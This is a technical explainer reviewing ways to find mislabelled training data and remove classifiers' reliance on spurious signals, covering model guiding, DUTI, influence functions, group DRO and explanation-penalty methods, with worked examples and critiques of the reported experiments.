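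The weighting can also give odd results. If one applicant has assets of 100,000 and a score of 0, and another has assets of 25,000 and a score of 1, the preferred weight is 0 because the first applicant counts four times as much. An applicant with no assets has no influence on the weight for assets, even if the expert considers the lack of assets very important. Concepts with larger values also count more. In the lending example, a mismatch on an income of 70,000 counts over 100 times as much as an equal mismatch on a credit score of 650.

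Because the scores can only be −1, 0 or 1, the term also pulls every weight towards one of these values, except in a tie. The expert meant +1 as "this should raise the output", but the formula uses it as a target of 1 for the weight. For the applicant in the lending example, weights of 1 on income, assets and credit score would give a credit limit of 70,000 + 25,000 + 650 = 95,650, but the expert's label is 10,000. The third and fourth terms of the objective then conflict, even though the expert's annotations are consistent.

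Rescaling the concepts and the labels to a common range would reduce the conflict but not remove it, and Adebayo doesn't mention doing so. If three uncorrelated concepts and the label all have a variance of 1, weights of 1 on all three concepts give predictions with a variance of 3, three times that of the labels they should match. A term that penalised only weights with the wrong sign, and non-zero weights where the expert entered 0, would be closer to what the expert meant.

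## What did the experiments on model guiding find?

Adebayo tested whether model guiding can find and correct wrong training labels, and whether it can find and remove a network's reliance on a spurious signal. Guiding did slightly worse on label errors than DUTI, the older method it extends, but it beat every other method in the comparison on spurious signals, often by a wide margin. The thesis describes these tests in about three pages and omits several details needed to judge how much the results show.

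### Four tasks with known faults

| Task | What the model predicts | Spurious signal |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | One of ten breeds, from a photograph | Image tag or blurred background |
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird, from a photograph | Landscape behind the bird |
| Bone age | One of five age groups, from a hand X-ray | Image tag or blurred background |
| Credit | A customer's credit limit | Probably gender |

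The dog photographs come from two public collections. For Waterbirds, researchers pasted pictures of birds onto landscapes so that the background usually predicts the type of bird. The dataset also includes annotations of the birds' parts, which can serve as concepts. The X-rays come from a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America, with 12,282 for training and 200 for testing. The credit data cover 11,480 men and 2,937 women with high incomes and record their age, assets and income. The thesis calls gender the "sensitive attribute" in the credit data and does not name a spurious signal.

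Adebayo reports fine-tuning a ResNet-50 in every experiment, but doesn't explain how this image network handled a table of ages, assets and incomes. The credit data appear in only one of the four sets of results, although credit is the only regression task and the thesis presents the update mainly for regression. The thesis has no results for a network that takes whole credit reports as input, as in the lending example.

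In the image tasks, researchers planted the spurious signals themselves, so they knew which signals the model should ignore. Planting also makes a good audit set easy to build. If they add tags to X-rays, they can leave them off the audit examples, but a hospital that has always tagged its pneumonia patients' X-rays would need untagged ones from elsewhere.

### How influence functions rank training labels

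For label errors, Adebayo compared guiding with DUTI and with influence functions, the training-point ranking method described earlier. To look for wrong labels, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how much the loss on an example would rise if the model had to do without it. They do this by scaling up the effect of a slight change in the example's weight:

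$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

Here n is the number of training examples and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. A high value means the model fits this label mainly because it was trained on the example, which is a reason to suspect the label.

A simple model could give everyone the same credit limit, the average of its training labels. If four labels are 10 and one is 20, in thousands, the model predicts 12. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1, and the gradient is −8 for the label of 20 and 2 for each label of 10. The estimates are 64/5 = 12.8 for the 20 and 4/5 = 0.8 for each 10. Removing the 20 would lower the prediction to 10 and raise the loss on that label from 32 to 50, an increase of 18. The estimate of 12.8 is too low, but it still ranks the odd label far above the others.

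Koh and Liang flipped a random 10 percent of the spam labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of influence and correcting any flipped labels. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going through the emails at random or in order of training loss.

Influence functions can be used without trusted examples. In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues instead used a version that ranks training labels by their effect on the loss on the trusted items. Adebayo doesn't specify which version he used, so his tests of influence functions may or may not have relied on the audit set.

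Influence functions may also be a weak baseline for a network as large as ResNet-50. The formula assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Koh and Liang found that the estimates still correlated at 0.86 with the results of actual retraining in a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters, but ResNet-50 has about 25 million. Adebayo himself cites *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) as evidence that the estimates may be inaccurate for deeper networks.

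### Results for label errors

Adebayo switched the labels of 20 percent of each training set and trained a network on the result. Each method then ranked the training examples by how likely their labels were to be wrong, and proposed corrections. All figures are AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Test | Model guiding | Influence functions | DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
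| Dog breeds | Finding wrong labels | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Waterbirds | Finding wrong labels | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Bone age | Finding wrong labels | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Dog breeds | Proposing the right label | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Waterbirds | Proposing the right label | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Bone age | Proposing the right label | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Guiding was better than influence functions at finding wrong labels on all three tasks, but worse than DUTI on all three, by 0.01 to 0.03. The differences on bone age are too small to support a firm conclusion, because the limited number of X-rays alone creates a margin of error of about ±0.01, and variation between training runs could add to it.

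Guiding requires concept values and importance scores that DUTI does not use, but they did not help guiding find wrong labels. This may be because carving reduces each picture to a few concept scores, which discards some of the evidence that a label is wrong. If DUTI worked from the network's full embedding, it would have kept that evidence. The thesis describes DUTI as tailored to kernel logistic regression but doesn't explain how Adebayo applied it to these networks.

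Adebayo concludes that guiding and DUTI also perform similarly at proposing corrections. That is fair for the dogs and birds, but not for bone age, where guiding scored 0.73 and DUTI 0.85. This gap is as large as guiding's lead over influence functions, which Adebayo counts as a win. The number of classes probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because guiding was only 0.02 behind DUTI on the ten dog breeds. Perhaps the concepts separated neighbouring age groups poorly.

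The scores for corrections are hard to interpret. AUROC measures a ranking, and the thesis doesn't define it for a proposed label. Waterbirds has only two classes, so a method that finds a wrong label has also found the correction, which is the other class. Yet all three methods scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower at correcting labels than at finding wrong ones, so the correction score must also measure something else.

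AUROC also doesn't show how useful the list would be to a radiologist. About 2,456 of the bone-age labels were wrong and 9,826 were right, so an AUROC of 0.85 means that, on average, about 1,470 correct labels rank above each wrong one. A radiologist with time for 50 X-rays needs to know how many of the top 50 labels are wrong, and that number can differ greatly between two rankings with the same AUROC.

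The next chapter of the thesis does report that figure, for a different tool. The tool adapts influence functions to rank training examples by their effect on a group's calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Adebayo flipped 10 percent of the labels at random, trained a logistic regression and counted the flipped labels among the 50 top-ranked examples. The adapted ranking found 10 to 40 percent more than the alternatives. These results have confidence intervals based on five models, while the results for model guiding have none.

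### Random and systematic errors

Adebayo doesn't say in the thesis how he chose which labels to switch. If he chose them at random, his tests left out systematic errors, for which trusted examples are most useful. A randomly mislabelled beagle stands out because the beagles around it are labelled correctly. But if a lender has rejected nearly all young applicants, each rejection looks consistent with the others. Zhang and colleagues consider systematic errors much harder to detect than random ones, and designed DUTI to handle them.

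One of their tests used 1,000 German loan applications, a dataset in which earlier work had suggested a bias against younger applicants. They trained a classifier on 620 older applicants and treated its decisions as correct. They then used it to label another 40 applicants, half of them young, who became the trusted items. The remaining 340 kept their original labels and formed the training set. The classifier's decisions differed from 96 of these labels, which they counted as errors. DUTI identified the errors with fewer false alarms than influence functions did. But some of these 96 labels may have been sound decisions that the classifier got wrong.

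The noisy sine curve described earlier shows why DUTI can do better. Influence functions flagged only training points near the trusted ones and missed half of the errors that DUTI flagged. DUTI refits the model as it changes labels, so each correction informs the next. Guiding keeps this part of DUTI and might share the advantage, but Adebayo reports no test with systematic label errors.

DUTI also had a larger share of trusted data in its original tests, with 40 trusted items for 340 loans and 160 for 400 handwritten digits. In the bone age test, the trusted items amounted to at most about 1 percent of the training set, but guiding and DUTI still found many of the switched labels.

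### Other ways to find wrong labels

Many automatic methods need no expert. A common approach is to train several classifiers and flag examples whose labels differ from the classifiers' predictions. Zhang and colleagues point out that these classifiers learn from the same faulty labels, so they can't detect a systematic bias. Other methods make training less sensitive to wrong labels, for example by giving suspicious examples less weight or by using trusted data to correct the loss. They can produce a more accurate model without giving the expert a list of errors to check. The thesis doesn't compare guiding with any of these methods.

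*Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data* combines DUTI with a visual tool, DataDebugger. The tool groups similar training examples on a map and highlights areas with many suspected errors. The user checks examples in those areas, and DUTI then uses them as trusted items to correct the rest. DataDebugger thus helps the user choose informative trusted items, whereas model guiding starts from a finished audit set.

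Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, applied influence functions to concept bottleneck models. They trained the models to predict the star rating of restaurant reviews from concepts such as food and service, and tested five language models as the encoder. After they gave wrong labels to 100 of the 1,755 training reviews, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. Setting the weight of the mislabelled reviews to zero brought accuracy back to within 0.2 points of the original.

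The experiment doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that influence functions can accurately identify misleading examples. The model's recovery was to be expected, because they removed 100 reviews that they had mislabelled themselves. The paper doesn't report how many of these the influence scores would have found.

*CLIF* also changed the labels of the three most helpful training reviews, and the influence of the top one barely moved, from 37.83 to 37.42. This is puzzling, because a wrong label should make a helpful review much less helpful. The paper therefore provides no detection score to compare with guiding's 0.77 to 0.90.

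*CLIF* also measures the influence of each concept. In one model, the influence of the most harmful concept shrank from −5.67 to −3.21 after the researchers disrupted that concept. Measuring influence resembles guiding's search for spurious signals, but "harmful" here refers to the effect on the model's predictions. A postcode that helps to predict past credit limits would count as helpful even though the auditor wants it removed, so an expert still has to judge which concepts ought to matter.

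*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues) traces a model's behaviour back to its training data through a concept. Ordinary influence functions start from one test example and tend to return training texts that share its wording. This method starts from a direction inside the network, such as a linear probe, which is the same kind of object as the concept directions in carving. Simple approximations matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster. They became less accurate when the data differed a lot from the training data, so they might be less accurate on audit X-rays from a second hospital.

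The related papers *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) address what to do after someone has found an error. Both use influence functions, instead of retraining, to estimate the parameters a model would have had without a given training example. In model guiding, this could be a quick way to restore a label after the expert rejects a proposed change. The method would suit the final linear layer better than the encoder, because the estimate is well defined when the loss is strongly convex.

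### Finding reliance on a spurious signal

Adebayo next tested how well guiding identifies the training examples that a network handled by relying on the spurious signal. He compared it with a common heuristic, which is to train a simple model, such as a linear one, and flag the examples it gets wrong. A simple model is expected to follow the easiest signal. If that signal is the background, the model will mistake a water bird on land for a land bird, and the mistake will reveal the spurious signal.

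| Task | Model guiding (AUROC) | Errors of a simple model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Bone age | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Credit | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Guiding led by a large margin, 0.19 to 0.28, but the comparison may not have been equal. The simple model errs where the signal pointed to the wrong class, while guiding flags examples whose concept contributions changed during the update, which the thesis describes as examples that contain the signal. If every dog with a tag is a beagle, a simple model that follows the tag gets these dogs right, so its errors are on other pictures. The thesis doesn't define the correct answer in the test, but if it was "every picture with a tag", the simple model had little chance of finding those pictures.

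The form of the scores could also matter. Guiding gives each example a graded score. If the simple model only sorted examples into right and wrong, most would tie, and ties lower the AUROC of an otherwise good detector. Ranking examples by the simple model's loss would have avoided the ties.

Guiding scored highly, but it can pick out tagged X-rays only if their concept scores differ from those of untagged ones. Either Adebayo included the tag in the concept library, which would mean someone already suspected it, or the tag had leaked into the scores for other concepts. The thesis doesn't list the concepts for any of the image tasks, but the supplied concepts in Waterbirds describe parts of the bird and not the landscape, so leakage seems likely there.

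Influence functions would have been a useful additional comparison in this test. Koh and Liang had already used them to trace a similar fault in a model that predicted which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed most of the young children from the training data, leaving four, of whom three had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of those errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the fault, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. Guiding uses concept weights to look for spurious signals, so it could miss a fault of this kind.

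### Removing the reliance

For the last test, Adebayo measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. In Waterbirds, each subgroup is a combination of bird type and background. A network that relies on the background can classify most pictures correctly and still fail on water birds over land, and an overall average would hide that failure.

Adebayo compared the updated network with ordinary training and with two methods designed to protect the worst group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average training loss with the loss of whichever group g currently has the highest:

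$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\underset{i\in g}{\text{mean}}\;\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, while spread spurious attribute (SSA) needs labels for only a small share of the data. SSA trains a model to predict the remaining labels, then trains the network in much the same way as group DRO.

| Task | Ordinary training | SSA | Group DRO | Model guiding |
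|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 61.1 | 65.3 | 63.7 | 85.5 |
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 93.1 |
| Bone age | 21.6 | 48.9 | 41.3 | 73.0 |

On the bone age dataset, ordinary training reached 21.6 percent accuracy in the worst group, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing among five classes. Guiding raised this to 73.0 percent. Guiding also beat the better of the two specialised methods by 24.1 percentage points on bone age, 20.2 on dog breeds and 3.9 on Waterbirds.

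Guiding's lead is much smaller on Waterbirds, the one established benchmark of the three. According to the thesis, Waterbirds and group DRO both come from the same 2019 paper, so good settings for that combination were already available. On the other two tasks, Adebayo had to choose settings for the competing methods himself, and poor choices would exaggerate guiding's lead. SSA's results suggest this may have happened. SSA has to guess the group labels that group DRO is given, so it would not normally do better, but it beat group DRO by 1.6 points on dog breeds and 7.6 on bone age.

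Chance could also account for some of the differences. The 200 test X-rays cover five age groups, or about 40 each if the groups are equal in size. At that size, an accuracy of 73 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Dividing each age group into X-rays with and without the signal would make the worst group even smaller. Guiding's lead on bone age is too large to dismiss as noise, but its size is very uncertain. Results from several training runs would have helped.

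The thesis also gives one figure per task, although the dog and bone-age tasks each had two kinds of spurious signal. A separate figure for the blur, which saliency maps and TCAV both missed, would have shown whether guiding can correct a fault that explanation methods don't reveal.

### What else could explain the gains

Adebayo reports results only for the complete method. An ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, would show where the improvement comes from. Carving alone might account for much of it on Waterbirds, where the concepts describe only the bird. Or it could come from the expert's labels or from the importance scores, the part that distinguishes guiding from DUTI. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* describes a similar repair in two separate steps, so a researcher can measure the model after each.

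The thesis also doesn't report how many labels the update changed in these tests. That number would be very informative, because the update normally works only by changing labels. If the labels in the worst-group tests were already correct, the update would have produced a better network but also a list of false label errors for the expert to reject.

The competing methods also used different information. Group DRO had group labels for the whole training set, which for bone age would mean 12,282 labels. Guiding had at most 150 audit examples, but it had much more information about each one, as well as a list of the concepts that ought to matter. Ordinary training had only the training data. No competing method in the worst-group test was trained on the audit examples, even by simple fine-tuning. The results therefore show that a network can improve a lot with this extra information, but they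 don't show that guiding is the best way to use it.

The thesis also doesn't give the size of the audit set for each task, so it's unclear how much annotation these results needed. If the bone-age result needed 150 annotated X-rays, a hospital with 25 could not count on matching it.

No independent replication appears to exist, and one would be difficult because the thesis has no appendix with experimental details for model guiding, though it has them for the chapters before and after. Anyone repeating the tests would have to guess the concept libraries, the audit examples, the penalty γ for changing labels and the groups used to compute the worst-group figures.

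## Can an expert's annotations be used without named concepts?

Model guiding needs a concept library, concept values for every audit example and a carved network before the expert's importance scores can affect the network. Most methods that train on explanations need none of these. Instead, the expert marks parts of the raw input, such as pixels in an X-ray, words in a credit report or columns in a table, and the training software penalises the network for relying on the wrong parts. The network keeps its original form, so it loses no accuracy to carving.

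As in explanation-guided learning, the objective is the ordinary loss plus λ times an explanation loss, which compares the network's current attributions with the expert's annotation. To lower this loss, the software has to differentiate the attributions with respect to the network's parameters. That rules out methods such as LIME, which estimate importance by repeatedly deleting parts of the input.

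### A penalty in place of new labels

The earlier example with five loan applicants shows how this differs from model guiding. For four of them, income and postcode agree. The fifth has a high income, a poor postcode and a low limit, and ordinary training gave a weight of 0 to income and 1 to the postcode. In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the postcode is simply the postcode's weight. An expert who marks the postcode as irrelevant can therefore add λ times the square of that weight to the mean squared error. Minimising the total gives these results:

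| λ | Weights (income, postcode) | Output for applicant 5 (label −1) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.37, 0.39) | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| 10 | (0.56, 0.06) | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Very large | (0.60, 0) | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The penalty removes the postcode without changing any label, but the model then fits the fifth applicant badly, and that applicant's label keeps the weight on income at 0.6 instead of 1. This is a sensible compromise if the lender had a good reason for the low limit, such as large debts. If the label was wrong, guiding works better because it also corrects the label.

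Without the fifth applicant, income and postcode always agree, so guiding's update gets no signal from the audit set. The penalty works here, because any λ above zero leads to weights of (1, 0), which fit all four labels perfectly.

### The input-gradient penalty

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced an explanation loss that many later methods use or adapt. One of its motivating cases is a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because patients with asthma in the data had received better care and done better as a result.

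The expert fills in a mask A, with a 1 for each feature d that should be irrelevant to example n and a 0 everywhere else. The explanation loss is

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2}$$

where ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class k. For a linear classifier with two classes, the derivative works out as (1 − 2p)w, where p is the probability of one class and w is the feature's weight. With p = 0.9 and w = 2 it is −1.6, so the penalty is 2.56. At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero whatever the weight, so an example on which the classifier is undecided does nothing to correct it.

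The expert's mask marks only irrelevant features. Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients on relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should often be small when the network is confident. They penalized gradients on the marked features rather than deleting the features, because the mask may be imprecise.

Two of their tests used data with a planted shortcut. In Decoy MNIST, every picture of a handwritten digit has a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures. An ordinary network reached 99.6 percent accuracy in training and 55 percent in testing. With the squares masked in every training picture, test accuracy rose to 96 percent, the same as the design reached on normal digits.

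The second dataset was a table that combined 30 measurements of breast tumours with four measurements of iris flowers. The classifier was right 92 percent of the time on average, but only 81 percent when the researchers removed the flower columns from the test data. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with and without those columns.

A third test measured how many annotations the penalty needs. Each tiny picture could be classified by either of two rules, and without annotations the networks always learned the one about the corner pixels. Masking the corners made them learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated pictures, or 5 percent of the dataset. When every training batch included annotated pictures, 50 were enough. A small audit set could therefore work if it appears in training often enough. Model guiding does something similar by giving each audit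 example far more weight than a training example.

Choosing λ is difficult because developers usually pick the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data. Held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so this method favours a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equally large. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

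Another procedure is meant for experts who can't say in advance which features are irrelevant. The software trains one network, masks the features with the largest gradients, trains a second network to avoid them, and repeats the process. The expert then chooses among networks that are accurate for different reasons. On Decoy MNIST, the second network ignored the squares well enough to recover normal accuracy without any annotation.

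### Penalising a group of features at once

A gradient describes the effect of one pixel at a time, while a hospital tag or a sticking plaster covers many pixels that matter together. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, therefore penalise the contribution of whole groups. They use contextual decomposition, which splits the network's score for a class into two parts. One part, β, is the contribution of a chosen group of features S, and the other, γ, is everything else. The explanation loss compares β with the expert's target, written expl:

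$$\sum_{i}\sum_{S}\left\lVert \beta(x_{i,S})-\text{expl}_{x_{i,S}}\right\rVert_1$$

Suppose a plaster in a skin photograph adds 3 to the score for "benign" and the rest of the picture subtracts 1. Then β is 3, γ is −1 and the score is 2. If the expert's target for the plaster is 0, the penalty is 3. This calculation leaves out a step that converts scores to probabilities.

Contextual decomposition computes the split layer by layer during the normal forward pass, while the gradient penalty needs the gradient of a gradient, which takes more memory and computation. Contextual decomposition also lets a developer freeze the early layers and train only the last few, which makes corrections quick. However, according to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), each type of layer needs its own rule for the split, so the method may be hard or impossible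 to use with some designs, including attention-based networks.

The main test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign ones show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can use the patches to recognise benign lesions. Software made the masks by dividing each picture into regions and marking those whose colour differed from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule would need changing for patients with other skin tones.

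| Training | AUROC, pictures without patches | AUROC, all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, leaving out pictures with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The penalty helped only slightly more than leaving out the pictures with patches, which needs no new method. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients impedes learning in this task. That conclusion may be too strong, because memory limits forced them to use small batches for the gradient penalty and kept them from searching widely for good settings.

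The difference was clearer on digits whose colour revealed the answer in training but misled the network in testing. The ordinary network and the one trained with the gradient penalty both scored 0.2 percent, while the one trained with contextual decomposition scored 31.0 percent. The researchers had penalised reliance on single pixels, which carry only colour, so the network had to make more use of groups of pixels, which carry shape. Still, 31 percent is a poor result, since converting the pictures to grey makes the task easy.

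The method also works on words. Rieger and colleagues altered film reviews so that "she" appeared only in positive ones and "he" only in negative ones, then set the target for gendered words to zero. Accuracy on test reviews containing these pronouns rose from 64.2 to 78.0 percent. Likewise, a loan officer could set a target of zero for the postcode in a credit report without adding it to a concept library.

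A target of zero isn't always the right choice. COMPAS is a table of criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. An ordinary network wrongly classed 47 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 22 percent of white ones. Hiding race from the network barely helped (44 and 23 percent), because other columns such as age are related to race. Rieger and colleagues instead trained the network to give race *more* importance, although an expert would probably have set its target to zero. The rates fell to 39 and 20 percent with no loss of accuracy.

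### Rewarding attribution inside a box

Outlining a tag or a lesion pixel by pixel is slow. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao and colleagues ask for a rectangle around the object instead. Their energy loss is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the rectangle, with a minus sign so that training increases it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}}=-\frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,a^{+}_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} a^{+}_{hw}}$$

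M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and a⁺ is the attribution with negative values set to zero. Consider an X-ray of only nine pixels, with a hospital tag in the top left corner and a box around the four pixels at the bottom right:

$$a=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&-1\\0&3&2\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The positive attributions add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 inside the box and 10 in the whole picture, so the loss is −0.6. If training cuts the tag's attribution from 4 to 1, the loss falls to −6/7, about −0.86.

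The loss also falls if the tag stays at 4 and the attributions inside the box double, because the share inside the box is then 12/16, or 0.75. A network can therefore lower its energy loss without reducing the tag's contribution.

The position of the attribution within the box makes no difference, which is useful because a rectangle around a bird also contains some sky. An older alternative, the L1 loss, divides the attributions by the largest one and compares each with the mask. In the example, the empty pixel in the corner of the box then adds exactly as much to the loss as the tag does, even if it shows only background. A third loss uses only the attributions inside the box, so it does not directly penalize attribution to the tag.

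Rao and colleagues compared these losses on two large photograph collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, in which a picture can show several kinds of object. To save time, they computed the explanation loss for one randomly chosen object class per picture in each batch. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of attribution inside the boxes. The L1 loss scored best on how well the highlighted area fills the box, which is roughly what that loss optimizes.

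### How few and how rough can the annotations be?

With boxes on 25 pictures from PASCAL VOC, or 1 percent of the training set, the energy loss raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points. The model's F1 score, which combines its rates of false alarms and missed objects, fell by only 0.3 points. Boxes on 10 percent of the pictures gave about as good results as boxes on all of them. The remaining pictures still had ordinary labels, so a developer can't train such a network from 25 pictures alone.

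Rao and colleagues then made the boxes up to 50 percent larger, to imitate a careless annotator. This hardly affected networks trained with the energy loss, but networks trained with the L1 loss did markedly worse. Larger boxes are a mild error, because they still contain the object. The test doesn't cover an expert who boxes the wrong thing.

The 23-point gain also comes from a measure that the network was trained to improve. A better test is Waterbirds-100, a version of the bird pictures in which the background predicts the type of bird perfectly during training. With boxes on 1 percent of the training pictures, averaged over four runs, the researchers found:

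| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 |

A gain of nearly 13 points in the worst group is substantial for so few boxes, but the network still misclassified over 40 percent of water birds on land. This result can't be compared with model guiding's higher score on the usual version of Waterbirds, because that version is much easier even for an ordinarily trained network.

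When test pictures resembled the training pictures, keeping attributions inside the boxes often reduced accuracy somewhat. For example, a nearby person can help a model recognize a bicycle if people and bicycles also appear together in the test set.

### Correcting explanations round by round

In all these designs, the expert annotates first and the network trains afterwards. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe an interactive version:

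1. The software picks an example and shows the expert the network's prediction and an explanation of it.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the right label.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the expert marks the parts that should not have counted.
4. The software adds this feedback to the training data, refits the network and picks another example.

The expert can react to what the network has learned without listing every relevant feature beforehand. Schramowski and colleagues consider this important in science, where even specialists may not know what a valid explanation looks like. A concept library depends on the expert already knowing this.

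The software can turn the parts marked in a correction into a mask for the gradient penalty by Ross and colleagues. It can instead create counterexamples, which are copies of the picture with the same label but random values in the marked parts. Counterexamples work with any kind of model because they change only the training data. On pictures of clothing with a misleading square in the corner, test accuracy was 48 percent without corrections, 82 percent with one counterexample per training picture, and 85 percent with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85 percent. These corrections came from a simulated expert who never made a mistake.

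In the main study, researchers inoculated sugar beet plants with a fungus that causes leaf spot, cut discs from the leaves, placed them on a nutrient gel and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. Of the 2,410 images, 504 showed healthy leaves. A network distinguished healthy from diseased leaves with 99 percent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class. This was suspicious because about half of the inoculated samples had no visible spots.

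Heatmaps showed that the network recognised diseased samples mainly from the gel, whose reflectance differed between the two groups. A biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the software masked everything except the leaf in each picture. The researchers then retrained the network with the penalty. To test it, they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average, computed in two ways.

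| Hyperspectral test images | Ordinary network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99 | 95 |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81 | 87 |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50 | 82 |

The last row is good evidence that the correction worked. With that background, the ordinary network was no better than guessing, while the corrected one still recognised most samples and its heatmaps highlighted the leaf spots. The corrected network scored 4 points lower on the original images, as expected if it had stopped using an easy shortcut.

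The same correction failed on ordinary colour versions of the pictures. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000 and never got the network to ignore the background completely. They think this is because the useful differences between healthy and diseased leaves lie mostly outside the visible range. Penalizing a shortcut works only if the data also contain something better for the network to learn.

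However, the plant study doesn't test the interactive part. The biologist made one decision, which the software applied to every image, so there were no further rounds. The researchers leave open how many rounds an expert would need. They also chose λ by looking at the resulting heatmaps, so the heatmaps are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects to this whole approach, arguing that penalising the wrong reasons does not necessarily teach the right ones, because a network that gives up one shortcut may find another. If the expert already knows the shortcut, removing it from the data is simpler. Describing the right reasons is also easier than listing every possible mistake. The biologist's mask partly avoids this objection because it ruled out everything except the leaf.

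*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a more recent interactive method in which the expert doesn't draw or mark anything. The software generates an altered version of a picture, and the expert compares the two and decides whether to include the new one in training or discard it. The experiments include a control "teacher" that decides at random, which shows whether the feedback itself helps or whether any extra pictures would do. Most of the experiments replaced the human with a network trained on data without the shortcut, and no real expert has such a network.

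### One description for a whole class

A radiologist could also describe the right reasons once and leave the individual pictures to software. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, do this with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both pictures and text. The expert writes a short description of how to recognise each class. The system then corrects an already trained network as follows:

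1. It selects the training pictures on which the network is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts make for easy decisions.
2. It computes an attribution map for each picture and groups the positive attributions into a few regions.
3. The vision-language model compares each region with the expert's description and argues whether the region is relevant.
4. A language model turns each argument into a yes or no, and the irrelevant regions become the mask A.
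5. The software fine-tunes the network with the penalty by Ross and colleagues, mixing the masked pictures with ordinary training pictures so that the network doesn't forget what it had learned correctly.

One test used X-rays of knees with and without arthritis. In the training set, half of the X-rays of healthy knees had a tag marking the left or right leg, but only 2.5 percent of the arthritic ones did. Correcting the network with 256 automatically masked X-rays raised its worst-group accuracy by 16 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6 over seven runs, and the network kept its overall accuracy. Balancing the groups by discarding training examples raised worst-group accuracy more on this task, but greatly reduced overall accuracy.

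Of the X-rays selected in the first step, 56 percent had a tag, compared with 25 percent of a random selection and 2 percent of those on which the network was least confident. An expert assembling annotations by hand might instead start with the hard cases, where the shortcut is rare.

The quality of the masks depends on the vision-language model. With GPT-4o, 87 percent of the rejected regions contained part of a tag, and worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points. The figures were 100 percent and 20 points with GPT-5, and 42 percent and 9 points with the cheaper GPT-4o mini. In a separate check, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with the choice of regions 88 percent of the time. They were not radiologists, so this supports the system's ability to spot tags and bandages more than its medical judgement. Koebler and colleagues did not intend the model to decide which part of the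 knee joint matters.

The masks can cover only regions that the attribution map highlights, and only faults that occupy a region of their own. It would be difficult to mask a blurred background that runs up to the edge of the bone, and impossible to mask a tint over the whole picture. The researchers also acknowledge that experts may find it hard to describe patterns they have learned to recognise intuitively.

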